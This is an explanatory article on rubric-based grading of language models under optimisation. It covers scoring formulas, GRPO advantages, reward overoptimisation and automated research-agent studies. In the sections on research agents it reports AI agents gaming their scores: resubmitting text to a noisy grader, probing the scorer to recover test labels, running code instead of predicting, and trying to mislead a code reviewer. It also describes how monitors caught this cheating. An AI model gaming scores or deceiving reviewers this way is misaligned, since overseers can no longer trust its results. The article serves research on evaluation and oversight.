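# Evaluation rubrics for automated optimisation: validity, grader drift and human spot-checking

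## Rubrics, graders and automated optimisation

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their use in artificial intelligence back to educational measurement. There, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often does the marking. It checks an answer against each criterion and can repeat this thousands of times without a human. Rubrics therefore suit work such as medical advice or research reports, which has no answer key for a program to check against.

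Developers use rubric scores to compare finished models. They now also feed the scores into automated processes that change a model, a prompt or a research method to raise its score. This second use is far more demanding because of how the scores are produced.

### From criteria to a score

A criterion is a single item in a rubric. Many rubrics for language models use criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Chen and colleagues call these atomic, to distinguish them from analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions separately, and from holistic marking, which gives one overall judgement. In a prompt for generating medical rubrics, *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a usable criterion as a yes/no judgement about exactly one thing, which does not overlap with other criteria and is specific to the case rather than generic like "medically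 accurate". A criterion's weight sets how much it counts, and a negative weight marks a fault that a good answer avoids. The grader is the language model that applies the rubric, and papers also call it a judge, verifier or autograder.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. The rubric has seven criteria. Applying the formula and recommending the 150 mEq dose have a weight of 5 each, and explaining why the first correction is only partial has a weight of 4. One criterion has a weight of −1 and penalises an answer that gives the full amount without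 mentioning the risk of overcorrection. A language model wrote the criteria from the reference answer, and the first one breaks the rule that each criterion should test one thing, because it requires the response to both identify the formula and apply it.

Here is a shorter rubric for the same question, next to a grader's verdicts on an imagined answer. The criteria are simplified, and the weights make the arithmetic easy.

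| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met |
| Explains that the first dose should correct only part of the deficit | 3 | not met |
| Notes that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 1 | met |
| Endorses giving the full 780 mEq within four hours | −3 | not met (fault avoided) |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into one number. They add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the weights of the faults that it avoids, and divide by the sum of all the weights with the minus signs dropped:

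$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. For the imagined answer, the numerator is 5 + 1 for the criteria met plus 3 for the fault avoided, and the denominator is 5 + 3 + 1 + 3, so the score is 9/12 = 0.75.

The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it can be odd. A blank page scores 3/12 = 0.25 because it contains no faults. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but then adds that the full 780 mEq would also be fine scores 9/12. The imagined answer, which explained too little but never endorsed a dangerous dose, gets the same score, though a physician would hardly call the two equally good.

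Other formulas are in use. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, subtract the weights of the faults that an answer commits and divide by the positive weights only, with a floor at 0. The imagined answer then gets 6/9, or 0.67, and the blank page gets nothing. Score levels from two papers are therefore not comparable unless the formulas match. (All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' own training data were positive, so the term for faults never came into play in their experiments.)

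Whatever the formula, the hard part is deciding whether each criterion is met. In Mahmoud and colleagues' set-up, the grader receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric in one message, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. It must reject a criterion unless the answer meets every part of it, relax that rule where the criterion merely lists examples, and mark a criterion that describes a fault as "met" when the answer commits that fault. Each of these steps leaves room for interpretation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are written in natural language, so ambiguous wording affects the training that relies on them.

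### Three loops that raise the score

An optimisation loop is any automated process that changes a model, prompt or method in order to raise a score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In Gunjal and colleagues' procedure the model under training, or policy, writes 16 answers to the same question, and a grader scores them against that question's rubric. An algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the better answers become more likely. "Better" means better than the rest of the group. Each answer $i$ with score $r_i$ gets an advantage, which *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives as

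$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update pushes the policy toward answers with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is 0 and the question teaches the policy nothing. Two brakes limit the change: a cap on how much any one update can gain by shifting probabilities, and a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model.

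If four answers score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If four other answers all deserve 0.50, but the grader wrongly credits one of them with the smallest criterion of the rubric above, worth 1/12, that answer's advantage is +1.73, higher than that of the best answer in the first group. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a small grading error can produce a large advantage when it is the only difference within a group. The two scoring formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which this normalisation removes, so the choice between them doesn't affect GRPO except where the floor at 0 applies. The advantage also applies equally to every word of the answer, so the update does not single out the sentence that earned the credit.

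Automatic prompt revision changes the text a model receives, not the model itself. According to *PromptOps* (2026), such methods search over instructions, worked examples or rubrics to improve an externally measured objective. One method, GEPA, has a language model reflect on earlier attempts and evolve new prompts from them. Another is OPRO, described in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), in which a language model proposes improved prompts from a record of past attempts. A person can read the winning prompt, unlike a model's parameters. But Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do little, so reading the prompt does not reveal its effects.

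Research agents are language models that plan and run experiments by themselves to find better methods. A 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes runs in which four to six agents share a task, such as finding a way to teach a model a new set of concepts. The agents submit hypotheses with results, a held-out metric scores every submission, and the scores go onto a leaderboard that all the agents can see. A run lasts about 16 hours and yields a couple of hundred submissions. The agents do not choose the metric. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on a similar system, in which the agent could change only the training settings and never questioned the metric it was raising. The paper calls this a result of the design and a reason the system can't be left to run entirely by itself.

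### Proxy scores, reliability and validity

An optimisation loop raises a proxy score, which stands in for the quality that people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving that quality. Some authors define it more narrowly. *RubricArmor* (2026), for instance, follows an earlier definition that requires the quality to get worse.

Wahi gives an example that only the wider definition covers. A loop was revising prompts to improve a defect-finding system, and a language model judged, among other things, whether the system's stated reasons matched the expected ones. One revised prompt raised the pass rate on that measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

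Mahmoud and colleagues separate two possible causes of such a gain. The grader may give credit that the answer has not earned, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters. To detect unearned credit, they compare the training grader with a reference grader, a panel of three stronger models whose scores are never used as reward. They treat the panel as more reliable than the training grader, but not as ground truth.

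Reliability is the degree to which the same work gets the same score on repeated grading. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for a stated purpose. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, grading medical answers by word count gives the same result every time, but the count provides almost no evidence of whether the advice is sound.

SWE-bench is a less artificial example. Models repair bugs in real programs, and each repair is run against a fixed set of tests. These tests normally give the same result for the same code. Yet *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an earlier project, UTBoost, found wrong repairs that passed because there were too few tests, and that the leaderboard's order changed when the project added more.

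An unreliable score causes a different problem. In one of the Arcadia Impact runs, the agents had to improve a blog post that a language model scored. They decided that the scoring was noisy and resubmitted the same text until one copy happened to score high. Some leaderboards, such as the one for solutions to mathematical problems in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), give the top place only to a submission that beats the current best by a minimum margin. This helps if the noise is smaller than the margin.

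### Why a score that ranks models well may fail in a loop

A score is valid for a particular use, so evidence for one use does not automatically carry over to another. When a developer ranks finished models that were developed without the grader, many of the grader's errors do little damage. Wahi points out that a grader that is too generous by the same amount on every output still ranks the outputs perfectly. Rare errors also have little effect on the average. If a grader mistakenly gives full marks to one answer in 200, a model's average score rises by at most half a percentage point.

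In a loop, the same grader judges outputs that the loop has selected for their scores. Suppose a system writes 200 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the grader wrongly gives full marks to one answer in 200 on average, the chance that the pool contains at least one undeserved full mark is about 63%, and if few good answers earn full marks, the undeserved one will usually win. Reinforcement learning goes further, because each update makes the winning kind of answer more common in the next round. Wahi, following earlier work, calls this amplification and notes that the optimiser only has to keep whatever scores high, without representing the grader's weakness in any way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same episode of borrowed vocabulary, adds that the record of revisions contained nothing to direct the optimiser to the judge's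 sensitivity to keywords. Imitating the judge's words was an easier way to score than finding defects more precisely.

A figure such as "the grader agrees with physicians on 90% of verdicts" describes only the answers sampled to measure it. The figure may no longer apply once optimisation has changed what the policy writes.

Failure is not certain, because an optimisation loop can move toward outputs that the grader happens to score accurately. Wahi cites work on selection among sampled answers in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or dip and recover, depending on the conditions. Wahi's paper presents a mathematical framework with no new experiments on language models, so it does not show which of these patterns is common with rubrics.

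Researchers hold three views on the prospects for optimising against rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues argue that explicit criteria give a better training signal than a single overall mark, and extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answer. A more sceptical view, which Wahi's analysis supports, is that a fixed rubric and grader become less trustworthy the harder a loop optimises against them, so developers need evidence of quality other than the score. The third view is that some work cannot yet be graded by rubric because nobody can write down what would make it good. The Arcadia Impact team comes close to this view when it calls the weighing of evidence on "fuzzy tasks" an open problem.

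## The case for optimising against explicit criteria

Anyone who trains a model on medical advice or research reports needs a way to score its answers, so rubrics only have to be better than the alternatives. The usual alternative is a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer and whose predictions serve as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues object that this takes large numbers of human comparisons, and that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length or formatting. A developer can't directly remove a reward model's preference for long answers. Asking a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 is cheaper, but the grader then has to infer what a good answer contains, and it may apply different standards to different answers.

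A rubric fixes the standard before grading starts. Its defenders expect this to make grading easier and to let people correct mistakes in the standard. Once people have checked the grader on a sample, it can score far more answers than they could.

### Narrow questions and readable criteria

A smaller and cheaper grader may be enough when a criterion is explicit, because whoever wrote the criterion has already applied the medical knowledge. For example, a grader mostly just has to read an answer about sodium bicarbonate to check whether it recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. If it had to judge how good the answer was overall, it would need to know the medicine, decide which parts of the answer matter and weigh them against each other.

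Splitting the judgement also averages out some errors. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of equal weight and the grader gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the random error in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.30 if the whole score depended on one such verdict. But the errors are probably not fully independent. A confident tone, for example, may lead the grader to wrongly credit several criteria in the same answer, and averaging would not remove those shared errors.

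Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help graders. They took 3,027 ideal answers, vetted by licensed clinicians, from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding outdated information. Grader models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, then rated both versions from 1 to 10. A question-specific rubric made graders of all sizes more likely to give the better answer the higher rating, and the smaller ones improved most.

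The test favoured rubrics because the best-performing ones were written from reference answers and each bad answer was a damaged copy of a good one. If o3 deleted a warning, the rubric probably had a criterion for that warning, but two answers from a model in training may differ in ways that no criterion covers. Still, rubrics written without reference answers also helped, though less, which suggests that the format itself contributes something.

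The second advantage is that people can read a rubric and fix it. Gunjal and colleagues give an example question about the solubility of boric acid in ethanol and benzene, which also asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The reference answer is a single sentence stating only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, and one with a weight of 4 requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility. A chemist who read the rubric would correct or delete that criterion within a minute, which would be impossible with a reward model trained on the same material because it has no written criteria.

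But someone has to read a rubric to catch its errors. The paper's two datasets, for medicine and science, contain about 305,000 criteria in total, and the misspelling appears even in an example chosen for publication. A reference answer can also constrain the criteria only loosely. In the boric acid rubric, only one of the seven criteria restates the reference answer, and the language model derived the other six from the question and its own knowledge.

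Training on written standards predates the work of Gunjal and colleagues. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model used a short list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. It then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, were closer to a rubric. A grader judged short propositions about a reply, such as whether a refusal contained a judgmental remark, and the developers added a weighted combination of the verdicts to the reward during safety training. Both methods applied general standards to many requests, whereas Gunjal and colleagues write a new rubric for every question.

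### Rubrics as Rewards, step by step

The method first appeared in July 2025, and the paper was later accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It starts with a question and a reference answer, which comes from a human expert or a stronger model. A language model (o3-mini or GPT-4o, both from OpenAI) reads the two and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. In practice the average was about 7.5, close to the minimum. Each criterion is a single sentence that a non-expert should be able to apply without looking anything up, and it begins with one of four labels:

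| Label | What it covers | Weight the model may assign | Weight used in explicit aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Style and extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.8 |

The paper compares two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. For this method, the experiments used a fixed weight for each label, shown in the last column, instead of the number the rubric's writer had assigned. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the question, the answer and the whole rubric at once and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and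 1.

GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the grader was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. A run had 300 updates with a batch size of 96, so the grader scored at least 28,800 answers, more than any panel of physicians would score for a single experiment.

The paper does not explain how its two descriptions of Pitfall criteria fit together. According to a footnote, they are phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a good answer meets them and gains credit. But the instructions for writing rubrics call for a negative weight and wording such as "Does not mention" or "Recommends", followed by the omission or mistake. If a program applied the positive weight of 0.8 to a criterion worded that way, an answer would gain credit for the fault. Anyone who reuses the method should check how these criteria are worded and weighted before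 training on them.

### What the training gained

Gunjal and colleagues compare their method with three simpler rewards. Simple-Likert is a plain rating from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Reference-Likert is the same rating, except that the grader also sees the reference answer. The third is a fixed list of four general criteria, which ask whether the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful. They tested the trained policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An earlier version of Gunjal and colleagues' paper gives these scores:

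| Model or reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the developer's own tuned version) | 0.236 | 0.360 |
| Simple-Likert | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Reference-Likert | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Fixed list of four criteria | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Explicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Explicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 0.298 | 0.303 |
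| Implicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Implicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The best rubric variants beat Simple-Likert by a relative 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% and 7% in the version accepted at ICLR.

The criteria have to fit the question, because the fixed list did no better than a plain rating on HealthBench. It is less clear how much the rubric adds to the reference answer it is based on. Reference-Likert scored 0.316 on HealthBench, almost the same as the best rubric variant, so information carried over from the reference answer may explain much of the rubrics' gain over Simple-Likert. In separate runs on HealthBench's own training questions, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 0.359 when o3-mini had seen the reference answers and 0.324 when it had not.

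Implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the criteria and then gives one overall rating, produced the best results. It outperformed explicit aggregation, in which the grader judges each criterion separately and fixed weights combine the judgements. This complicates the argument about narrow questions. Gunjal and colleagues think, plausibly, that the grader balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. However, implicit ratings are harder to audit. A developer can trace a low explicit score to the criterion that the answer failed, but a rating of 6 out of 10 does not show which criteria lowered it.

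The results also don't show that the labels and the Pitfall criteria help much. In further runs with implicit aggregation, policies trained on complete rubrics scored 0.372 on HealthBench, the same as those trained without Pitfall criteria. Policies scored 0.388 when the rubrics had no labels and 0.349 when they had only Essential criteria. The wider range of criteria therefore helped, but the priority labels made no clear difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models find it hard to write useful pitfalls because this requires predicting how the policy will go wrong.

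Runs in which only the grader changed give some support for using small graders. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as grader, rubrics raised the policy's score from 0.220 to 0.267. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the score was 0.249 without rubrics and 0.250 with them. Rubrics never lowered the score in this comparison, but the benefit did not follow a simple pattern.

A larger concern is that, in the main results, gpt-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and applied the clinicians' criteria in the HealthBench test. The HealthBench scores could have risen partly because the policy learned to write in a way that gpt-4o-mini overrates. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have known answers. But the best rubric variant led Simple-Likert there by about 0.045, only slightly more than its own standard deviation of 0.041 over four runs.

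Later work gives some independent support. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with GRPO. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks that did not come from those documents, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These problems have definite answers, so a model cannot do better on them merely by learning what the training grader rewards.

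### Research agents with a measurable target

The same reasoning applies to methods as well as answers. If a research problem has an explicit score, research agents can test hundreds of ideas against it, and people can spend their time choosing the score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this in two studies in 2026.

In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small model acts as a teacher and labels examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The setting is a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

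$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $a$ is performance on a test set, and the ceiling is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. The score is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace and a shared forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Some of their methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.

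The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, and so chose the best of many attempts on the same test set that measured their success. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The results on other tasks are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

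One of the agents' methods also failed to help at production scale. The team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure and gained 0.5 points, within the noise. According to the full report, this method had recovered 0.78 of the gap, well below the best, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would have fared. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a usable signal from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

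The agents also tried to game the score. On the mathematics task, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, the student was supposed to predict whether a program worked, but agents ran the programs instead. Agents also worked out correct test labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the scoring service returned a higher score. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries.

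This score came from comparing predictions with known labels, without a rubric or language-model grader. That is about as explicit as a target can be, yet agents still found ways around the intended problem. Using a different kind of test question did not solve this, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too. A defender of explicit criteria can reply that a better experimental design would prevent these shortcuts, and the second study is largely an attempt at such a design.

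### A second study with more safeguards

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known faults in small open-weight models. These included sycophancy (giving up a correct view because the user disagrees), deception, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 shared a leaderboard and spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods.

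A proposed method first had to pass a review. The agent described it in a short paper before there were any results, and a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code. The reviewer rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied training answers from a stronger model. A second check compared the code with the description and rejected the method if they differed materially. The scoring program accepted only the exact code that had been approved.

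The approved code trained the model for about 30 minutes, and the agent submitted the trained model, not a list of predictions. This blocks the trick of changing one prediction at a time. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples. Each fault had between three and five benchmarks from different sources, and the study combined them as follows:

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}}\right)^{1/n}$$

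For each benchmark $b$, $s_b^{0}$ is the untrained model's score and $s_b$ is the trained model's. The fraction is the share of the headroom (the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one) that the method closed. $S$ is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If the score on even one benchmark does not improve, $S$ is zero. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting one weak benchmark and neglecting the rest. In a separate test, the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, and the results did not generalise.

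The researchers hid a further benchmark under a user account that the agents' processes could not read. The agents knew that it existed but not what it was. On all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The researchers then used the benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing. This meant it was no longer a neutral test of that method, so they added a final audit that they did not use to select anything.

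The audit used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a situation meant to provoke the fault and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also kept their gains on the hidden benchmarks when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

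On the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, the best methods closed 26% of the headroom for sycophancy, 40% for hallucination, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of up to 221 noisy scores, a bias the researchers acknowledge. The hidden benchmarks and the audit are better evidence that the models' behaviour changed.

The capability check was the weakest of the safeguards. It was meant to reject any method that damaged a model's general abilities, as measured by MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K and IFEval (a test of following precise instructions). But it rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods,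 by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. Anthropic's summary of the study said the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", a stronger claim than these figures support. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make the more careful claim that the check rules out a collapse.

Some agents still cheated under these rules. After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), which the researchers excluded from the reported results. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Some had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and some had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. A few had done more than one of these.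 Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but adds that this may not hold for later models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

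In the same study, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

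The best argument for explicit criteria is probably that they concentrate human effort where mistakes would spread furthest. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. The benchmark could then score every submission without them, but any scoring fault they had missed would affect every submission.

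### How far the benchmark results carry over to rubrics

Many of the scorers in these studies are not rubrics. The first study compared predictions with correct labels. In the second, some benchmarks match an answer against a rule or compare the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, while others use a language model to grade free text or a whole conversation. The results show that agents can raise a well-guarded set of scores and produce real changes in behaviour. They are weaker evidence about a single language model that applies weighted criteria to open-ended work, because fluent writing can influence a language model's grade but not the result of a string match.

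The choice of tasks also matters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked faults that public benchmarks already measure, partly so that they could test fixes objectively instead of relying on fallible human judgement. They warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge.

Petri is the part of the second study most like a rubric, because its judge receives a written scale for each fault. For disguised harmful requests, a 1 means a clear refusal, 5 to 7 means meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 means concrete, usable help. In the main experiment this scale served only as a final check.

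In another part of the study, the Petri audit score became the optimisation target. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected attempts that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or made it more aware of being tested. But because the agent had optimised against the audit, the audit was no longer an independent test of the result.

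## The case that a fixed rubric fails under optimisation

Sceptics accept that training on a rubric usually helps at first. But they argue that a fixed, imperfect score stops being a useful measure of quality if a loop optimises it for long enough, so developers have to limit the optimisation or keep changing the score. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

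*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen with rubrics. Large datasets contain many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary gets credit for that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Because the criterion never changes, the grader keeps rewarding the habit at every later step.

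### The rise and fall of true reward

The classic evidence concerns reward models and predates rubric training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far one can optimise against a reward model before real quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

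They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

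$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The starting model's reward is set to 0. The coefficient $a$ reflects the early gain, and $b$ reflects the damage that builds up. Both have to be fitted separately for each method.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward under best-of-n sampling is 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, and falls back to 0 at $d = 10$, leaving no net gain from the optimisation. These coefficients were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per question, whereas Gao and colleagues' largest test used 60,000, or $d \approx 3.2$. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the second formula peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to 0 at $d \approx 7.4$.

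The small reward model's own score rose throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who watched only that score could not detect the peak.

Larger reward models and more training labels reduced the damage from optimisation. Penalising KL divergence during training worked like stopping early and did not raise the true reward available at a given divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

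Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing the reward model during training with one trained on fresh labels. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final reward. In the reinforcement-learning example, a single run to $d \approx 7.4$ gains nothing, but four stages over the same distance gain about 5.1, because each stage ends before its own peak. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up, and they did not test it. Still, it shows why sceptics expect a changing score to remain useful for longer under optimisation than a fixed one.

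Later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data adds about 6 to it. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted curve.

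None of these formulas was fitted to a rubric. A rubric is not trained on comparisons, and its criteria might be harder to exploit than a reward model's learned preferences.

### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025; ICLR 2026) that over-optimisation comes mainly from grading errors among the best answers, where a grader has to separate excellent work from very good work.

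Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The trained policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong answers. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with proxy score $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

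$$Q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential weights high scores so heavily that, with $\beta = 0.1$, 99% of the trained policy's answers come from the half that the proxy scores highest. A perfect proxy gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the proxy's ranking of the worse half of the answers leaves the average just under 0.90, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers the average to 0.60. In that last case, the average approaches 0.50, the starting model's average, as the penalty weakens. The KL divergence is the same for all three proxies at any given $\beta$, so the developer cannot use it to tell which one they have.

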